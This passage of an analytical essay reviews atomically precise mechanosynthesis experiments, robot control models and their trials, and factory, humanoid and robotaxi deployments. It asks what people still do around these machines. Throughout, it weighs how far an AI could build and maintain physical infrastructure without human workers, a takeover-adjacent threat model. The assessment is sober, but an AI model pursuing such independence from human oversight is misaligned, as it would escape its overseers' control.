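In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) solved this by swapping the roles of tip and surface. They scattered specially made molecules over a flat silicon wafer. Each molecule has a cage containing one germanium atom, three legs that attach it to the wafer, and a pair of carbon atoms pointing upwards under a protective cap of iodine. Instead of a sharp tip, the microscope has a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall. Heating the pyramid at 1,200 °C for five minutes leaves a clean, flat terrace at its end, tens of nanometres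 across, where the atoms form a regular grid.

When the pyramid passes over an upright molecule, the molecule acts as the sharp tip, and the microscope records an image of the pyramid's flat end. The researchers build on that end, using the molecules both to image it and to react with it.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed each pair of carbon atoms like this:

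1. They coated the end of the pyramid with hydrogen, so that its silicon atoms had almost no unused bonds.
2. With voltage pulses they knocked off two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough in the surface, which left two silicon atoms ready to react.
3. Away from the building site, they raised the voltage to remove the iodine cap from one molecule. A jump in the height of the image and a loss of detail told them that the cap had gone.
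4. They lined up the exposed carbon with the middle of the trough and set the voltage to zero, so that only movement would drive the reaction.
5. They brought the surfaces together and drew them apart, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time and taking an image after every try, until the image changed.
6. They moved to a fresh molecule, still capped, and used it to inspect the result.

As the surfaces come together, the carbon bonds to one of the silicon atoms. As they separate, one bond in the chain has to break, nearly always the one between carbon and germanium. The carbon pair then tips over and bonds to the other silicon atom. This uses up the molecule, so the next pair has to come from a new one.

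The experiments took place in a very hard vacuum at about 4 kelvin, or −269 °C.

### Hydrogen, carbon and silicon

Barrera and colleagues started by pulling single hydrogen atoms off silicon. They removed exactly one atom in 27 of 28 trials, but only 20 of those 27 atoms came from the targeted spot. In the remaining trial, the molecule broke between attempts and the next push stripped a whole patch. They then tried to remove a second atom beside the first. All 24 of these trials removed one atom, and 21 produced the intended pair of bare sites.

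Cowie and colleagues then built a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four steps, and repeated each step many times.

| Step | Successes | Success rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% (89–96%) |
| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% (91–99%) |
| Add a pair to one of them, making a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% (81–97%) |
| Do the same to the other | 27 of 32 | 84% (68–93%) |

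They also placed nine separate pairs in the shape of an X, and the pairs stayed in place for days or weeks while the microscope kept running. The chains matter more than the X because they contain new bonds between the placed pieces of carbon, and a diamond part would need millions of those bonds. A flat chain of four atoms is still much simpler than diamond, where every carbon atom inside the crystal bonds to four others.

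On silicon without the hydrogen coating, the same molecule was much less predictable. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. It often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. They then designed a molecule to remove silicon deliberately, with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium so that it would hold on to its carbon pair more tightly. It removed silicon in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin, a temperature that cheap liquid nitrogen can reach. They used it to cut an L shape about ten atoms in size.

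So whether a tool lets go of its load, which was Smalley's "sticky fingers" worry, depended here on the choice of a single atom. But 163 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2 per cent. Drexler's smallest self-copying machine would need reactions that fail less than once in 10⁸ tries. Showing that a reaction is that reliable, with similar confidence, would take about 300 million runs without a failure.

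### Who has checked the results

All three papers are preprints from the company that hopes to sell the technology. All of Blue's co-authors work or have worked there, and the company has filed patents on the method. It treats the underlying data as its intellectual property, though academics can request more data. *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication based on inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy and molecular tools* (Blue, Ahmed and colleagues) and *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM* (Thanabalasingam, 2026), a conference talk in June, both list the hydrogen paper as submitted for peer review. As of early October 2026, no journal seems to have published any of the three, and no other laboratory seems to have reported repeating the work.

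The identity of the products is the claim that most needs an outside check, because an STM image shows where electrons flow easily but doesn't identify the elements. Cowie and colleagues make a good case for the carbon pair by comparing images with simulations, ruling out known defects, and pointing to the same structure made by a different method. Their case for the four-carbon chain is weaker, because nobody had reported one on silicon before and the simulated image has a feature that the real one lacks. They attribute the difference to the microscope's limited resolution. They may well be right, but the A-Lab's measurements also plausibly matched simulations for materials that the lab later had to reclassify.

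None of the papers reports that AI designed the molecules or ran the experiments. Blue and colleagues say they used Microsoft's Copilot to imitate a referee's comments on their draft. Elsewhere in the field, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). Combining such a system with CBN's method seems feasible, since much of the work is taking an image, deciding what it shows and moving a set distance.

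### From eight atoms to a cube

Multiplying the four success rates in the table gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing the eight-atom pattern, if nobody repaired mistakes and the bare sites were always ready. Longer sequences are much less likely to succeed. At 93 per cent per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.93¹⁰⁰, or about 0.07 per cent.

Repairs would change this a great deal. Suppose a step fails with probability *f*, and that after each failure the builder manages to restore the site with probability *r* and tries again. The chance that the step eventually succeeds is

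(1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f* × *r*)

If 7 per cent of steps fail and the builder can repair 90 per cent of failures, each step succeeds 99.3 per cent of the time, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.07 per cent without repair to 47 per cent. If the builder can repair 99 per cent of failures, it rises to 93 per cent.

CBN's method suits this approach because the researchers already inspect the site after every step. Blue and colleagues made one simple repair, using another molecule to pick up a stray silicon atom that a reaction had left on the surface. Nobody has shown how to remove a carbon pair that has bonded in the wrong place. The strong bonds that keep a correct pair in position for weeks would probably make a misplaced one hard to remove.

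Even a perfect process would be extremely slow. A cube of diamond 100 nanometres wide contains about 1.8 × 10⁸ atoms. If a microscope placed two atoms every ten minutes, day and night, the cube would take about 1,700 years to build. This assumed rate may be generous, because each placement requires many images. The self-copying box that Freitas and Merkle describe is about as wide but mostly hollow, and its 20 million atoms would take 190 years. Drexler expected each device to perform a million operations per second, which is 600 million times faster than one every ten minutes.

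A thousand microscopes working at once could each make one 10-nanometre-wide block of the cube in about 20 months. Someone would then have to join the blocks with atomic precision, which is the second item on the Nanofactory Collaboration's list. Nobody has demonstrated this with parts like these.

Putting many silicon points on one chip would be cheaper, but positioning them would be harder than making them. Barrera and colleagues etched an array of points about 4 thousandths of a millimetre apart to study how they respond to heat. At that spacing, a chip 3 millimetres wide could hold half a million. But if the whole chip moved as one piece, a tilt of a tenth of a degree would raise one edge about 5 thousandths of a millimetre above the other, a hundred thousand times the depth of each step the researchers take towards a reaction. The molecules also land at random, so the points wouldn't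 all face a molecule at the same time. Each point would probably need its own motors, and the molecules would need to sit in a regular grid.

Drexler's machines were meant to make their own motors, but CBN's reactions so far can only add carbon pairs to silicon and remove hydrogen or silicon atoms. The reactions also require liquid helium, vacuum pumps, silicon wafers and a chemistry laboratory to make the molecules, so using this method today would lengthen an AI's supply chain.

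### The softer route

The soft route largely avoids the speed problem because the molecules assemble themselves. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, a chemist mixes one long strand of DNA with about 200 short ones. Each short strand sticks to chosen places on the long one, and together they fold it into a planned shape as the mixture cools. One test tube can produce billions of copies at once. Researchers have used this method to make hinges, arms and, in 2022, a rotary motor.

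But DNA is floppy. By the earlier jitter formula, the tip of a DNA arm 25 nanometres long would stray by roughly 2 nanometres at room temperature, more than ten times the length of a bond in diamond. Such an arm can carry a molecule from one side of a platform to the other, but it isn't precise enough to target one atom rather than its neighbour. Building with it would require molecules that react only in the right place, as they do in cells.

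Designed proteins can now do more than stick to a target. In 2025 David Baker's group reported that a third molecule can make pairs of designed proteins separate up to 5,700 times faster than they would on their own. That year the group also reported enzymes, designed from scratch, that carry out a reaction with several steps. A protein machine would need both abilities, among others, and both work in water at ordinary temperatures.

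Chemists also make molecular machines that are neither DNA nor protein. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester built a ring that travels along a molecular thread and picks up three amino acids in order, a little like a ribosome. In 2025 the group used molecular motors, driven by a chemical fuel, to twist the strands of a gel, which shrank the gel. Vast numbers of these motors together produced a movement that people could see.

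These systems make far more copies than CBN does, and under much easier conditions, but none builds a stiff solid atom by atom. The Nanofactory Collaboration accepts that factories could be made of DNA or protein, but argues that their products could never approach the strength or heat resistance of diamond. This limit matters if the goal is Drexler's nanofactory, but less for the partly biological machines that Cotra has in mind, since living cells already copy themselves without diamond.

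### What the calculations got right

Theory gave CBN a good start. Allis said he had worked on the theory for "over 22 years" before he could report experiments (quoted in Future Timeline, 2026). The carbon pair, the diamond-like cage and the use of germanium to release the carbon all appear in calculations by Freitas, Merkle and their colleagues from about two decades earlier.

Apart from those ideas, the real tool is mostly different from the calculated one. The calculated tool had two germanium atoms, sat on the end of a moving tip, worked on diamond and could be reloaded, whereas the real one has a single germanium atom, stands on a wafer, works on silicon and can be used only once. Preparing the surface mattered as much as the design of the tool. The same molecule left its carbon behind about half the time on bare silicon, but placed it correctly 93 per cent of the time on two prepared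 sites.

The calculations were least helpful where two outcomes had nearly the same energy. Cowie and colleagues calculated the strength of the two bonds that could break when the tool withdraws. The germanium-carbon bond was stronger than the silicon-carbon bond by 0.06 electronvolts (1.4 kilocalories per mole), which suggests that the carbon would usually stay on the tool. In the experiments it usually came off. A fuller simulation of the whole movement does reproduce this result, but the difference in bond strength is within the normal error of DFT, so the bond strengths alone could not have reliably predicted which bond would break.

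Replacing germanium with carbon strengthened the equivalent bond on the tool by about 6 kilocalories per mole. Blue and colleagues predicted that the new tool would favour removing silicon, and it removed silicon every time. This fits Drexler's advice to rely only on reactions with a wide margin. An AI that followed this advice could probably skip many of the experiments to choose a tool.

An AI would have had more trouble skipping the work on the apparatus. Before they settled on heating the pyramid, Barrera and colleagues tried to shape silicon tips inside the microscope by pushing them into the surface and pulling them away under high voltage. Getting a usable tip took anywhere from a few hours to a month. They still don't know why only some of the molecules give good images of hydrogen-coated silicon, or what happens when one suddenly stops working. Stray contaminants or the way a molecule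 landed may be responsible.

Hardly anybody was running experiments for much of the two decades between the calculations and the carbon chains, so that gap is a poor estimate of how long the experiments needed. Moriarty's group spent ten months on diamond, and CBN has not said how many rounds it took to get from its first molecule to its first carbon pair.

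## Controlled trials of robots that learn to handle objects

Researchers can already test robots that handle ordinary objects by giving them a task and counting how often they succeed. In 2026 trials, the best robots usually succeeded at tasks they had practised, but robots usually failed at completely new tasks. Those failures are a problem for an AI without human workers, because it would have to handle non-routine repairs.

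### From camera images to movement

Most factory robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. A robot control model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, so nobody has to program each one. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* traces the current approach to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google took a large language model that could also process images and trained it to output robot actions. When researchers told the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, it carried the can towards her photograph, although she was not in the model's robot data. The model had learned from internet data what she looked like and from robot data how to move a can.

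Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, has described a more recent model in detail. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, explain that it has about five billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them belong to a model that Google had already trained on images and text. To move a robot, π0.7 repeats a short cycle:

1. It takes in images from up to four cameras, including some from the last few seconds, along with the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "pick up the peeler".
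2. A smaller part of the network starts with 50 random movements and refines them in five steps into a usable plan. On most of the company's robots, the plan covers one second.
3. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements, and the cycle starts again with new images.

The random start solves a problem with learning from people. If half of them reach around the left side of a cup and half around the right, a model that learned the average of their movements would knock the cup over. Refining a random plan lets the model settle on one side. The model also makes a new plan at least about every half second, so the robot can react if a shirt slips out of its grip.

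Much of the training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, for example with a virtual-reality headset or a second arm that the robot copies. A computer records the images and movements, and training adjusts the network until it produces similar movements from similar images. Teleoperation takes a lot of human time, so developers also use other data. Videos of people show what to do, though they don't include motor commands. Simulations let a model practise without wearing out a robot. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries a task repeatedly and training makes the behaviour that worked more likely.

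π0.7 learned from all of these except simulation, which Ai and colleagues don't list among its sources. Its data even includes failed attempts, which people labelled with a quality score from 1 to 5 and a note of any mistakes. When the robot is working, the company simply asks for quality 5 and no mistakes. In a test on folding laundry, a version of the model without these labels could get worse when it received more data of mixed quality, while the version with labels kept improving.

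### What the developers report

Ai and colleagues say π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time at tasks in its training data. It succeeds 60 to 80 per cent of the time at new tasks, or at familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them.

Ai and colleagues' most careful comparison with people involved folding shirts. The company had recorded people folding laundry with small, light robot arms, then tested π0.7 on the task with two heavy industrial arms for which it had no laundry data. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who had also never folded a shirt with the heavy arms, made three attempts each and reportedly succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time, though thirty pass-or-fail attempts can't produce exactly that figure. With so few attempts, the operators' true success rate could be anywhere from about 63 to 90 per cent.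 The trial also didn't compare π0.7 with people using their own hands, and Ai and colleagues compare its speed only with that of the company's earlier models.

*π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's blog post about the same model, describes a test in which the company told a robot to put a sweet potato in an air fryer. After a few false starts, the robot did part of the task but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then trained a second model to give those instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person. Staff later searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related data from another project. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data, it is hard to be sure that any task is really new.

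Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 model on robots in 30 homes they had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and put them away, or make a bed, all of which they had practised elsewhere. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, they completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a model that hadn't first trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* adds that the results come from the company and have not had independent peer review.

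Google DeepMind released two robot models in 2026, which Carolina Parada, its head of robotics, announced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* in July and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* in November. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that the company tried Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow and using a pipette. Its success rate was 30 to 100 per cent higher than its predecessor's, and it worked 20 to 30 per cent faster. The relative success figures are hard to interpret, because a rate that doubled could have risen from 5 to 10 per cent or from 45 to 90 per cent.

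Google also reported results from two Mercedes-Benz factories, where humanoid robots running the model picked loose parts out of bins and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed. After a few weeks of extra training, the robots succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that closing the remaining 4 per cent would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Parada said that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different things.

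### A larger comparison across laboratories

Developers choose which tasks to report, so independent comparisons are valuable. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions chose their own tasks and compared pairs of models without knowing which was which. They ran more than 600 comparisons, all with the same kind of robot.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar but much larger trial in *RoboColosseum*. For 41 days in September and October 2026, they tested eight AI systems at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. An evaluator made up each task using whatever was nearby, and two systems attempted it one after the other on the same robot. None of the systems had practised the task.

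In 5,699 of these comparisons, most attempts failed. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories, such as stacking things or handling cloth, and no system completed more than 13 per cent of the tasks in any category. The systems succeeded 31 per cent of the time on tasks that people rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, but only 0.4 per cent of the time on those rated 9 or 10.

In a second set of trials, five robot control models trained on the tasks before attempting them. For each of 20 tasks, people recorded 100 teleoperated demonstrations with the same robot at the same site. The models trained on these recordings, then attempted each task 25 times. The table gives average success rates over the five tasks for each robot.

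| Robot | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap single arm | 82% | 37% |
| Research-grade single arm | 84% | 16% |
| Pair of arms | 94% | 20% |
| Walking humanoid | 0% | 0% |

The humanoid's tasks were putting a plate in a rack, carrying a box, folding a towel, loading a washing machine and hanging up keys. The five models made 625 attempts between them and never completed a task.

A model's performance on new tasks was a poor predictor of how well it learned from demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's older model π0.5 ranked last of the five on the research-grade arm when the tasks were new, and first after training on the demonstrations. The two sets of trials used different tasks and different starting versions of the models, so the training may not explain the whole change in rank.

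RoboColosseum isn't completely independent either, because several of its researchers also built MolmoAct2, which did best of the five robot control models in all six categories of new tasks. Evaluators didn't know which model they were watching, so deliberate favouritism is unlikely. But for two of the robots, every model had trained on data from the MolmoAct2 project, which may have suited MolmoAct2 better than the others.

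The trials also left out π0.7, Helix 2.5 and Gemini Robotics 2.5, so the 13 per cent figure probably understates what the best robots can do. I still expect those models to do much worse on tasks an evaluator makes up on the spot than on the ones their developers report. Figure's 56 per cent was for three tasks its robots had trained to do, and Google's 96 per cent was for one task.

### Hands, data or control?

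Roboticists disagree about what is holding robots back. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, emphasises hands and touch. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, summarises him as arguing that we don't have sensors that could record the signals people use to guide their hands. If so, robots can't learn touch from more video. Lee agrees that hands are a serious problem, since picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Collier also mentions a common reply that robots could make up for poor touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that see less well than eyes.

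Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that robots have far less data to learn from than language models do. The 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words, that trained GPT-3 in 2020 would take a person about 1,800 years to read without a break. The touch data that Google used for Gemini Robotics 2.5 covers 5,000 hours, or about seven months. The comparison is rough, because an hour of robot data contains much more information than an hour of reading, but the gap is clearly large.

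Cotra thinks robots' "brains" are probably a bigger problem than their bodies. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues more firmly in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that hardware is not the bottleneck, because machines already do skilled work when people control them. Teleoperated machines have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since built structures under the sea and performed surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Binder also expects engineers to redesign the work, for instance by attaching tools directly to a robot's arm so it doesn't need to grip them.

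RoboColosseum's demonstrations directly test this argument. To record them, people had to do all 20 tasks with the same robots that the models later controlled. A person wearing a headset could make the humanoid hang up keys and load a washing machine, but no model that learned from those recordings managed either task. The hardware was therefore good enough for these tasks, and the models failed because they didn't control it well enough. The evidence would be stronger if we knew how often the people failed, since the team wanted high-quality recordings and may have discarded bad attempts.

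In the shirt-folding study, however, skilled operators new to the heavy arms failed about one time in five, roughly as often as π0.7 did. Physical Intelligence says the arms are hard to control and the grippers imprecise. The operators would probably have improved with practice.

Brooks's claim is harder to test. π0.7 folds shirts, makes espresso and peels vegetables using two-fingered grippers, cameras and information about its joints, so these tasks don't require a human-like hand. But they are fairly forgiving. A shirt doesn't break if a robot grips it too hard, and it can be a little crooked and still count as folded.

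Some of RoboColosseum's failures might come from a lack of touch. After practice, MolmoAct2 got a laptop lid nearly shut in 24 of 25 attempts but closed it completely in only seven. The difference between a closed lid and a nearly closed one is barely visible on camera, but a person would feel it. But π0.5 closed the same lid 17 times and succeeded in all 25 attempts at a microwave task, so better control may be enough without touch. None of the 20 tasks involved starting a screw by feel or pushing in a connector behind a panel, which is the kind of thing a repair robot would have to do.

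Binder's examples of the split hook and the early machines for handling radioactive material are good evidence that simple fingers are enough for a lot of work, but weaker evidence that robots can do without any sense of force. Someone using a split hook can feel the pull of the cable through a harness, and the early machines passed forces back to the operator's hands. Surgery supports him better, because surgeons operated for many years with robots that gave them almost no feeling of force.

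The trials strongly support Goldberg's view that data matters. Training on human behaviour raised Helix 2.5's success rate from 9 to 56 per cent. The variety of the data seems to matter as well as the quantity. π0.7 did much worse on new tasks when Ai and colleagues removed the 20 per cent of their robot data that covered the widest range of tasks than when they removed a random 20 per cent.

But this doesn't contradict Cotra and Binder, because a shortage of data is one reason for poor control. The shortage may be temporary, because recordings of people are cheaper to collect than teleoperated demonstrations and robots produce more data as they work.

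Binder also argues that an AI able to do every remote job could operate a robot, because some remote jobs require spatial reasoning and real-time control. RoboColosseum tested a weaker version of this idea by letting three general-purpose AI systems control robots. In 901 comparisons with specialised robot models, the general systems got further with the task 394 times, the robot models 265 times, and the rest were ties. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the robot models on average, while Grok 4.7 did worse.

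That is impressive for systems designed mainly to work with text, images and computers, and it gives Binder some support. But the same systems are very good at mathematics and programming, and still failed at most of the physical tasks. This doesn't refute Binder, since he doesn't consider current systems to be artificial general intelligence, but it suggests that their physical skill is much weaker than the skills people usually have in mind when they call an AI intelligent.

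### How much practice would an AI need?

Most useful robots still need practice for each job. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), Physical Intelligence offers companies a service for training its latest models on their own data.

The amount of practice may be manageable. If each demonstration took two minutes, recording 100 for a task would take a little over three hours. At that rate, 17 people working full time could record demonstrations for 10,000 tasks in a year. Once a model has learned a task on one robot, the owner can copy it to every robot of the same kind.

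An AI without people would need another way to teach its robots. In the air-fryer trial, a person's spoken instructions were enough to get π0.7 through a new task without any new recordings of movements, and a language model might be able to give such instructions too. The AI could also use simulation or let robots learn from their own attempts. Google says that simulated trials made from camera recordings help its robots learn new objects and scenes faster, but Nguyen and colleagues caution that results in simulation don't always carry over to real robots.

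These experiments are much easier than the ones in mechanosynthesis. A robot can attempt a task every few minutes, many robots can practise at once, and it is usually obvious whether an attempt succeeded. But practice on one job doesn't prepare a robot for every way that job can go wrong.

### Reliability over many steps

A robot that works alone has to be far more reliable than one that works beside a person. Small failure rates add up over a long job. The table shows the chance of finishing a job without a failure if all its steps are equally reliable and independent of each other.

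| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 66% | 1.7% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A small improvement in the success rate of each step, from 99 to 99.9 per cent, raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37 to 90 per cent. The same arithmetic makes some disappointing results look more promising. If making a bed takes ten steps, a 56 per cent success rate for the whole task means each step succeeds about 94 per cent of the time. Raising that to 99 per cent would let the robot make the bed about nine times out of ten.

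The table leaves out second attempts, which would help here just as repairs would in mechanosynthesis. A dropped towel is easy to put right, but a stripped screw thread may not be, and a mistake the robot doesn't notice can ruin every later step.

For now, people deal with many of the failures. If Google's 96 per cent refers to whole trays of parts, and a robot fills a tray every two minutes, it would fail about once every 50 minutes. One worker could easily look after several robots. A thousand robots would fail 20 times a minute, and an AI without people would need other machines to deal with those failures. One company that packs orders with Physical Intelligence's models writes on the developer's website that each new model has been more reliable, but it still has a team that steps in remotely.

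### Wear, repair and rare failures

As with CBN's molecular tools, a perfect score in a short trial leaves a lot of uncertainty. After training on demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in all 25 attempts at sweeping up with a dustpan. A robot that fails one time in nine would have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 25 times in a row. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and those attempts would have to cover the conditions the robot will meet at work, including unusual ones.

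Rare failures can also do the most damage. In RoboColosseum, evaluators stopped one model after a single attempt at opening a drawer and another after nine attempts at the microwave, because continuing was unsafe. Up to 30 full-time operators watched the robots and reset the objects. Without somebody to stop it, a robot that pushes too hard could damage itself or the machine it is meant to maintain.

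A few dozen attempts also put very little wear on the hardware. Lee thinks prototypes that run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days are far behind the human body, which can work for decades and heals its own cuts. He gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears out. A better control model might make the motor last longer, but it couldn't stop the motor from eventually wearing out.

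Lee also thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, with bigger knobs, for example. The same approach could make robots easier to repair, with joints that another robot could pull out and replace in one piece. To test whether this would make robots self-sufficient, researchers would have to leave a group of them with spare parts for a year or more, let them repair each other, and count how often a person had to intervene.

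## Robots, factories and AI agents in use, and where people remain

Nobody seems to have published the results of such a test. The nearest substitute is the record of machines already in use. Their owners want to pay as few people as possible, so the jobs people still do around them are a fair guide to what machines can't yet do cheaply. Some of those jobs exist only because a person costs less than another machine, so the record probably overstates how much an AI would strictly need people.

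### Industrial robots

Most robots at work are arms bolted to a factory floor. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association, counted 5 million of them in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). Factories installed over 600,000 in 2025, 59 per cent of them in China.

Even so, factory workers greatly outnumber robots. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) give a world average of 152 robots for every 10,000 factory employees, or one for every 66 people. South Korea has the highest density, with about one for every nine.

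Robots also wear out. The total grew by about 410,000 in 2025, so roughly 190,000 older machines must have dropped out of the count. IFR usually assumes that an industrial robot lasts twelve years. An AI that relied on 5 million robots would therefore have to build over 400,000 a year to keep the number steady.

In the debate with Cotra, Lee explains that so many people remain in factories because, for most tasks, a simple robot that does 90 per cent of the work is cheaper and easier to repair than a humanoid. The factory then pays a person to do the rest, such as carrying a box of parts to the robot. He expects this arrangement to last a long time.

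A few factories go further. FANUC, a Japanese company that makes industrial robots, has run a "lights-out" plant near Mount Fuji since 2001. Robots there help to make more robots, and according to press reports from the time, they could work for up to 30 days without supervision. This is probably the closest existing thing to machines that reproduce themselves. But people service the machines between these runs, and FANUC buys its chips and raw materials from companies that employ many people. There seems to be no public figure for the hours of maintenance. A 30-day run is also too short to show how long the plant could operate without people, because a part such as a bearing may last five years before somebody has to replace it.

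In a more ordinary case, the New York Times reported in 2012 that Philips' shaver factory in the Dutch town of Drachten had 128 robot arms and several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many workers as a sister plant in China.

### Humanoids, and one of them at BMW

Humanoid robots could in principle take over the carrying and loading. Estimates of how many exist vary widely. For 2025, IFR counted about 7,000, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Professional service robot shipments expand 24 per cent globally* (2026). The research firm Omdia counted over 13,000, according to Fortune (2026), and another research firm, IDC (2026), counted over 18,000.

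The figures for humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 are higher but no closer together. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives 19,100 worldwide. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists that figure, Counterpoint Research's 22,000, and a Chinese alliance's claim of over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000.

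Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. IFR's figure covers only machines over 140 centimetres tall that companies sell for commercial and professional use. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, complains that its rival Agibot counts robots on wheels.

What the robots do matters more here than how many there are. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that over 60 per cent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment or into research and data collection. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports Counterpoint's full breakdown. Manufacturing took 12.8 per cent and logistics 4.9 per cent, together about 3,900 of 22,000 robots. The firm that counted 19,100 says over 70 per cent went to "industrial and commercial" uses, but that category may well include guides and performers.

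Most humanoid robots in factories are still being tested. Susanne Bieller, general secretary of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), said that carmakers have single- or double-digit numbers of them in their plants, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. The IFR adds that current applications often need a person to control the robot remotely.

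Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* is one of the more detailed accounts of a humanoid robot at work. For eleven months in 2025, the company tested and then ran its Figure 02 model at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot took three sheet-metal parts from a rack and put them on a fixture, where ordinary industrial robots welded them. It had to place the parts to within 5 millimetres and finish each cycle in 84 seconds. The humanoid was doing the job Lee describes a person doing, bringing parts to a simpler robot.

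Figure says the robot worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. At three parts per cycle, that is about 30,000 cycles, which would take 700 hours at the required speed. The robot may have spent the other 550 hours being tested, waiting for the line or working more slowly.

The company aimed for over 99 per cent of cycles in each shift to be correct and for no human interventions. Assembly Magazine noted that the company did not publish how close it came to these targets. A ten-hour shift has about 430 cycles, so even a robot that met the first target could misplace parts four times a shift. If a person had to correct each mistake, the robot would miss the second target every day.

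The forearm, which packs a lot of wiring and three moving joints into a small space that gets hot, failed most often. Figure needed months of real use to learn which part to fix. It then redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model, removing a circuit board and the cables that flexed with every movement. But 1,250 hours is less than eight weeks of running day and night, so slower kinds of wear would have had little time to appear.

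BMW has since given the newer model a different job. Torka explains in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that it will sort loose components into a trolley, which an automated vehicle takes to the assembly line. People then fit the components to the car.

### Waymo and Starship

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Alphabet, has gone much further in removing people from the work itself. In February 2026, its 3,000 cars gave over 400,000 rides a week with nobody at the wheel. Waymo (2026) says it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 300 full-time employees.

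Waymo's remote assistance workers respond to requests from its robotaxis but don't drive them. About half of these workers are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A special team in the United States deals with crashes, the police and tow trucks. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only that team could move a stopped car.

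By October, Waymo's service had grown to 4,000 cars in 15 cities. KSL's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* describes plans for 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. In California alone, Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in September, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

Besides the 300 assistants, Waymo needs depot staff to charge and maintain the cars (UA.News, *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*), and there seems to be no public count of these staff. Information about the remote workers is scarce too. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven American companies how often people intervene, among other things, and complained of "a stunning lack of transparency".

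A driverless Waymo car can't drive away if a passenger leaves a door open, and in Atlanta the company has paid DoorDash couriers a few dollars to go and shut it. Waymo could design a door that closes itself, so this problem is probably temporary. But the company found it only by running thousands of cars, and other small physical problems that stop a car are likely to turn up.

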